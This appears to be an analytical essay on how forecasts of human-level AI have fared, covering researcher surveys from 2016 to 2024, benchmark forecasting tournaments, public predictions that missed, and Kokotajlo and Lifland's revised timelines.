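Critics often complain that forecasters always say human-level AI is twenty or thirty years away. Public statements from before and after 2000 do give similar distances, although the evidence is weak and the earlier and later statements come mostly from different people. AI Impacts thinks the similarity is some evidence that forecasters aren't using information about the world, since the world has changed, if only because time has passed. But it adds that this evidence is weaker than it seems, because some reasonable forecasts keep giving the same number of years as time passes.

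The constant yearly chance is an example. If t years have gone by without human-level AI, the chance of waiting at least another s years is

2^(−(t+s)/m) / 2^(−t/m) = 2^(−s/m).

The result does not depend on t, the time already waited. A forecaster who said "twenty years" in 1960 should therefore say "twenty years" again in 1980 and in 2000 if nothing else has changed. In the same way, a radioactive atom with a half-life of twenty years has an even chance of decaying in the next twenty, however old it is.

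Whether it is reasonable to keep predicting human-level AI the same number of years away depends on what is missing. Armstrong and colleagues distinguish "grind", where steady work will reach the goal, from "insight", where someone needs a new idea. The time left to finish a bridge should shrink by about a year every year, and if it doesn't, the engineers planned badly. An insight could come at any time. Their example was the Riemann hypothesis, a mathematical problem that had been open for 155 years when they wrote in 2014. A forecaster who thinks human-level AI mainly needs an insight therefore has a good reason not to shorten the forecast each year.

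All this assumes that the forecaster knows the yearly chance, and nobody does. Each uneventful year is then a sign that the chance is low, so the distance should grow. Suppose that human-level AI arrives at some unknown rate r, which makes the chance of t years without it e^(−rt). Suppose also that at the start every value of r seemed equally plausible. After t years of waiting, the chance of at least s more is

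∫e^(−r(t+s)) dr / ∫e^(−rt) dr = [1/(t+s)] / [1/t] = t/(t+s),

where both integrals run from zero to infinity. This equals one half when s = t, so the median remaining wait is as long as the wait so far. Someone who counts from 1956 and knows nothing else should have said 20 years in 1976 and 50 years in 2006.

The rule can't be used on its own in the first year, because it gives a wait of zero. A forecaster who started with a median of 20 years can fix this by counting as if 20 uneventful years had already passed. The median remaining wait in 1976 is then 40 years, and each further uneventful year moves the predicted date two years later. This forecaster would also have been less surprised by the long wait, having given a 22% chance (20/90) of no human-level AI by 2026, compared with 9% for someone who was sure of the yearly chance.

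Good's dates fall between the two patterns. In 1959 his central guess was 20 years, and in 1970 he guessed 1994. Keeping the distance constant would have given 1990, and the rule for an unknown rate would have given 2001. So he wasn't simply repeating his earlier figure of 20 years, though the comparison is rough because his target had changed.

Visible progress, by contrast, should shorten the expected wait. Suppose that human-level AI needs two breakthroughs in sequence, each with a median wait of 20 years. The median wait for both is about 48 years at the start and stays there until the first breakthrough, when it drops to 20. A forecaster who doesn't know the yearly chance of a breakthrough but sees real progress has one reason to lengthen the estimated wait and another to shorten it, and the two can cancel out.

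A constant distance between forecasts and their predicted dates therefore doesn't show that forecasters were careless, that they chose dates too far off to be checked, or that they were right. It does count against anyone who claimed to know how much work remained, since their estimates should have shrunk as the work was done. It also counts against confident forecasters. Suppose that in 1960, 1980 and 2000 someone predicted human-level AI within twenty years. The chance that all three forecasts fail is one in eight if each had a 50% chance of being right, but one in a thousand if each had a 90% chance.

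A better test would be whether forecasts changed after important news. Someone who says "twenty years" after a decade of disappointments and again after a decade of breakthroughs is probably ignoring some of the evidence. The early record is too thin for this test because it has hardly any individual forecasts from the 1970s and 1980s, when researchers had the most disappointments to take into account.

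## How forecasts made since 2016 have turned out

Since 2016, thousands of people have taken part in surveys and forecasting tournaments that used questions about AI with fixed wording and deadlines. Most of their dates for human-level AI are still in the future, so nobody can score them yet. But the deadlines for many forecasts of narrower achievements have passed, and a few forecasters have recorded how their dates for human-level AI changed.

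### Four surveys of AI researchers

In *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?*, Grace, Salvatier and colleagues (2017) reported the first of four surveys of people who publish at leading AI conferences. They wrote to 1,634 researchers in May and June 2016, and 352 replied. Their definition of human-level AI was demanding: "unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers." They also asked a similar-sounding question about when machines could do every job.

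Katja Grace led further rounds in 2022, 2023 and 2024 with nearly identical questions, as AI Impacts' *FAQ* explains. The results of the 2024 round came out only in September 2026, and the Hungarian news site Portfolio reports them in *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026). Each date in this table is the year by which the combined answers gave a 50% chance.

| Survey | Respondents | Every task | Distance | Every job |
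|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 352 | 2061 | 45 years | 2136 |
| 2022 | 738 | 2060 | 37 years | 2164 |
| 2023 | 2,778 | 2047 | 24 years | 2116 |
| 2024 | 1,580 | 2042 | 18 years | 2098 |

Between 2016 and 2024, the number of years AI researchers expected to wait for human-level AI fell by 27. It would have fallen by only eight if they had kept to the date they gave in 2016. So they have not been saying that human-level AI is always the same number of years away.

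Most of the change came between the summer of 2022 and October 2023, a period that included the launches of ChatGPT and GPT-4. The most likely explanation is that progress surprised the researchers. Having different respondents doesn't seem to explain the shift. Grace's team invited authors from six publication venues in 2023 instead of two, but found that people from the old and new venues held similar opinions. The wording doesn't explain it either, because in 2023 even the version of the question that produces later forecasts gave a date 34 years away, less than the 37 years for both versions combined in 2022.

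The 2042 forecast could still be wrong, because researchers may have been about right in 2016 and become too optimistic since. The answers about jobs are another reason for caution. A machine that can do every task can presumably do every job, yet the 2024 respondents expected machines to be able to do every job 56 years later than every task, so they can't have meant both dates literally. The 2024 survey also had a response rate of only 10%, down from 21% in 2016, and Portfolio reports that it probably underrepresents researchers at the leading AI companies, which now publish less.

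The date has passed for only one part of these forecasts. The 2016 respondents gave a 10% chance of human-level AI within nine years. It didn't arrive in that time, which was the outcome they thought most likely.

The narrower forecasts from 2016 are more informative. Researchers gave AI a 50% chance of outperforming people at translation by 2024, at writing high-school essays by 2026, at driving a truck by 2027, at retail work by 2031 and at surgery by 2053. GPT-4 could translate well and write a decent school essay in 2023, so the first two dates were, if anything, a little late. The date for truck driving may prove too early. Respondents in 2022 and 2023 gave later dates than the 2016 group for truck driving, retail work and surgery.

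They gave an earlier date for AI researchers, the job the 2016 group had expected to last longest of the four it was asked about. The 2016 median was 80 years among people with a first degree from Europe and about 124 years among those with one from North America.

Of 18 tasks that Grace and colleagues compared with the 2016 survey, 15 had later dates in the newer surveys. This seems to show that the 2016 researchers were too optimistic, but some of the shift may be an artefact. The survey kept its old tasks whether or not AI could already do them, and respondents in 2023 had to name 2023 or later. Suppose the 2016 group expected AI to do a task by 2021, and AI could do it in 2020. The 2023 respondents would still have to give a later date. A later date could therefore mean that the first forecast was too early, or only that respondents didn't know AI could already do the task.

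### Forecasts of test scores

Forecasts about benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions or tasks for testing AI, are easier to score. The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament included several. Between June and October 2022, 169 superforecasters and subject experts made predictions about threats to humanity, and the organisers rewarded accuracy. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* covers the 38 of the tournament's 172 questions whose answers were known by mid-2025.

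On AI, both groups expected much less than happened. Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* gives the probabilities they assigned to the results that AI systems went on to achieve:

| Result | Experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH (competition-style mathematics) | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| Score on MMLU (exam questions from many subjects) | 25% | 7.2% |
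| Score on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |

An event with a 20% chance should happen one time in five, so no single row shows that a forecaster was careless, but all four together are harder to excuse. The results weren't independent, because better language models helped with every one. If they had been, the chance of all four would have been about 1 in 32,000 by the superforecasters' figures and about 1 in 500 by the experts'. But the chance of all four can't be higher than the chance of the least likely one, so it was at most 2.3% by the superforecasters' figures and 8.6% by the experts'.

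The participants were too optimistic about some other technologies. They expected green hydrogen to cost $3.50 to $4.50 per kilogram in 2024, but it cost $7.50. They also expected machines to capture at least 30 times as much carbon dioxide from the air as the machines actually captured. For AI, the participants had some warning that benchmark forecasts could be too low. In July 2022, while the tournament was under way, the forecaster Eli Lifland wrote that he and others had already badly underestimated progress on MATH and MMLU.

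An earlier tournament had a more mixed result. In 2019, the grant-maker Open Philanthropy commissioned 111 questions about AI progress on the forecasting site Metaculus, with prize money. *Takeaways from the Metaculus AI Progress Tournament* (Prieto, 2023) analysed the 69 that had clear answers by June 2023, measuring where each true value fell in the range that forecasters had considered possible. The true values would be spread evenly if the forecasts were unbiased, but would usually fall near the top if forecasters expected too little progress and near the bottom if they expected too much.

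Over all 69 questions, the forecasts were too optimistic, but they underestimated scores on benchmarks. They overestimated computing power and the number of AI papers. They also slightly overestimated economic measures such as the value of technology companies, though by no more than chance could explain. When the forecasters were too optimistic, the true value was often lower than nine-tenths of the outcomes they had thought possible.

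Prieto raises the possibility that AI does better on tests than in the real world, but explains why his data only weakly support it. One of the computing questions was about supercomputers that mostly run scientific simulations, and the number of papers in a six-month period may depend on conference deadlines. Most of the questions also closed before or just after ChatGPT and GPT-4 appeared, so they provide little evidence about the years since.

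Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, worked with two partners to score a newer set of forecasts. Around the start of 2025, 421 people predicted what the state of AI would be at the end of that year.

| Measure | At the time | Median forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine-learning research problems) | 0.61 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-Bench Verified (fixing software) | 71.7% | 88% | 80.9% |
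| Cybench (hacking competitions) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld (using a computer) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 24% | 40% | 40.7% |
| Yearly revenue rate of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| Americans who call computers or technology the country's top problem | about 0.4% | 2% | 0.625% |

These forecasters were very close on two of the five benchmarks, too low by 20 points on Cybench and 13 points on OSWorld, and too high by 7 points on SWE-Bench. One might have suspected them of wishful thinking, because most had found the survey through a newsletter or social media account about AI, and half expected machines to outperform people at every task by 2030. Epoch AI also found no significant difference in benchmark accuracy between people who expected human-level AI by 2030 and people who expected it later.

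Forecasters were furthest off on revenue, which they underestimated even though enthusiasts should have been most likely to overestimate it. This was partly because the survey gave them an outdated figure for OpenAI. With up-to-date numbers, the three companies' combined revenue rate at the end of 2024 was about $6.4 billion, so a forecaster who expected it to triple would have predicted $19.2 billion, still far below the outcome. Many forecasters were also overconfident. The ranges they thought 80% likely to contain the true revenue contained it only 58% of the time.

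Experts have also underestimated AI progress more recently. The median expert on LEAP, the regular panel of AI experts, predicted that the best AI would score 14% on a set of hard programming problems in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 33% soon after the survey closed. The problems change over time, so a later score could be lower.

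In spring 2026, the panel forecast the length of the longest software task that AI would complete with 80% reliability by the end of the year, measured by the time a human expert needs for it. The record was 1.5 hours when the survey opened, and the experts' median forecast was 3.4 hours. Before the survey closed, a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model had reached 3.1 hours, according to the Forecasting Research Institute.

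### Bold public forecasts that missed

Geoffrey Hinton's 2016 forecast about radiologists, which had a 2021 deadline, is probably the best-known recent failure. Several more had 2025 deadlines. The wording and verdicts in this table come from jessicata's yearly list.

| Forecaster | Forecast | Due | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Elon Musk, 2024 | "AI will probably be smarter than any single human next year" | End of 2025 | Mostly false |
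| Dario Amodei, head of Anthropic, 2025 | "In 3 to 6 months… AI is writing 90 percent of the code" | September 2025 | False "in the relevant sense" |
| @kimmonismus, a social media commentator, 2025 | After six more months of improvement, the AI agent Manus "will replace 50% of all white collar jobs" | Late 2025 | False |
| @chatgpt21, a social media commentator, 2025 | "75% on humanity's last exam by the end of the year" | End of 2025 | False: the best score was 37.2% |

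The first two verdicts needed some judgement. AI in 2025 was better than almost everyone at some things and worse than a child at others, so "smarter than any single human" has no clear test. Amodei didn't specify what share of which code he meant. jessicata rejects counting lines, since a short script can generate any number of them, but one commenter thought a line count was the natural reading. Another cited an analysis that found the forecast false even by that measure at Amodei's own company. AI now writes most of the code at the leading labs, so Amodei was right about the direction but expected the change too soon.

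That seems to be common among company leaders. Todd found that, over the past 18 months, readers would have done well to assume that whatever the leaders promised in six months would take six to 18 months. Even with this correction, the forecast about white-collar jobs would have been wrong, and Hinton's would still have been far off.

*AI 2027*, the scenario that Lifland, Daniel Kokotajlo and others published in April 2025, was also too early, though by less. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) found that measurable progress had run at about 65% of the scenario's pace. With more data, they raised this to about 75% in July 2026. At those rates, a development that takes a year in the scenario takes 16 to 18 months in reality. They were grading their own predictions, and the result depends on how they combine them, since the median for individual predictions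 was 84%.

Some prominent public forecasts have done well. Of the settled forecasts in the AI Forecast Ledger, the one success was the prediction that an AI would win Olympiad gold by 2025. Astral Codex Ten judges that Kokotajlo got nearly all of his 2021 forecast right. He expected AI to beat people at the board game Diplomacy in 2025, but it did so in 2022. He also predicted a wave of AI propaganda that never came.

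### How Kokotajlo and Lifland changed their dates

Kokotajlo and Lifland have also published a history of their dates for human-level AI, which they now define as AI that outperforms top experts at virtually all tasks. AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* lists the year by which each of them gave it an even chance:

| When | Kokotajlo | Lifland |
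|---|---|---|
| 2018 | 2070 | no record |
| Early 2020 | 2050 | no record |
| 2021 | 2029 | 2060 |
| 2022 | 2027 (December) | 2050 (July) |
| January 2024 | 2027 | 2038 |
| April 2025 | 2028 | 2031 |
| January 2026 | End of 2030 | Start of 2035 |

Kokotajlo's first two dates are rough, because the project inferred them from the probabilities he had given for human-level AI by 2040. His November 2020 forecast of 2030 was for a "point of no return" rather than for human-level AI itself.

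In 2021 Lifland gave a date of 2060 because he assumed that people interested in AI and AI safety were biased towards early dates, or selected for expecting them, and he adjusted for it. Someone who had read about publication bias might do the same. A year later he moved his date to 2050, after AI did much better on MATH and MMLU than he had expected, and by April 2025 he had moved it to 2031. Unless his recent forecasts are badly wrong, the adjustment made his 2021 forecast worse.

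Both men then moved their dates later. In January 2026, Kokotajlo put human-level AI about five years away, slightly further than in December 2022. He and Lifland moved their dates earlier again within months, so those two forecasts alone don't show the old habit of pushing the date back whenever it comes near. AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved Kokotajlo's date for AI that could replace a company's software engineers from late 2029 to mid-2028, and in November the whole group moved to much earlier dates.

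The November change came because some of the most famous early forecasters had expected too little acceleration. Lifland and colleagues estimated that AI was speeding up AI progress by a factor of 1.7. Less than three months earlier, the chance of that much acceleration by November was less than 4% even in Kokotajlo's version of their model, the most aggressive one.

Newspapers made the revisions look larger and the original forecast more confident than they were. In the winter of 2025–26, the Guardian, the Independent and others reported that Kokotajlo had delayed his timeline. The AI Futures Project objects that several articles compared the *most likely* year from the original forecast, 2027, with a newer median. If someone gives AI a 20% chance of arriving in 2027 and smaller chances in each of many later years, for example, 2027 is the most likely year, but the median could be 2031.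 Kokotajlo's median had actually moved from 2028 to the end of 2030. The group hadn't been confident about 2027, but putting the year in the scenario's title was bound to give that impression.

Other forecasters changed their minds at about the same times. *A visualization of changing AGI timelines, 2023 − 2026* (2026) shows that in 2025 people moved their predicted dates later, and in 2026 they moved them earlier again. They were presumably reacting to the same news and to each other.

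### Do surveys run late and famous forecasts early?

When asked to forecast AI progress, people were often too cautious, while the famous forecasts that people volunteered were often too bold. Publication bias would produce such a gap, but it can't explain why the survey answers were too cautious. If people's private beliefs were right on average and only the bold ones became famous, the survey answers would be about right.

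Part of the contrast comes from how forecasts are worded. Musk and Amodei each predicted that something would happen *by* a date, and such a forecast can fail only by being too early. If someone in 2022 had predicted Olympiad gold by 2035, a scorer would now mark it correct, though it was ten years too late. A forecast of a benchmark score can be too high or too low. Selection also contributes. jessicata found that most of the predictions about 2025 had been too optimistic, but adds that the people who make striking predictions about the near future are the ones who expect AI to be impressive.

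The surveys and tournaments also asked mostly about test scores, while most of the famous failures concerned jobs and work. An AI can pass an exam as soon as someone builds it, but employers need years to reorganise around it, and cheaper work can increase demand for the people who do it, as happened in radiology. A fair comparison needs public forecasts about benchmarks or surveys about the economy, but few of either exist. Of the public forecasts about benchmarks, the one of 75% on Humanity's Last Exam was twice the actual score, and the one about Olympiad gold was right. The surveyed forecasters were far too low on AI companies' revenue and too high on public concern about technology. With so few cases, it is hard to tell whether the kind of forecaster or the kind of question affects accuracy more.

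The two kinds of forecast can at least be compared directly on Olympiad gold. The public forecast was right, while the superforecasters had given gold a one in 43 chance. But one event chosen because it happened proves little, since it would be easy to list equally ambitious public forecasts that were wrong.

Todd's comparison is the most useful because it covers several groups over the same period. The forecasters who were too early were mostly company leaders. A reader who trusted the superforecasters would have done worse than one who moved the leaders' dates back by several months. But this result comes from 18 months of unusually fast progress. Forecasters in the Metaculus tournament, held mostly before ChatGPT's release, showed no overall bias.

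It is also unclear how much these scores bear on dates for human-level AI. In the 2022 tournament, the people who made the most accurate short-term forecasts held much the same range of views about long-term risks as everyone else, so their accuracy doesn't make any one view more credible. The Forecasting Research Institute also asked participants whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom would affirm by 2030 that general AI exists, which will provide a more direct test. Superforecasters put the chance at 1%, and experts put it at 9%.
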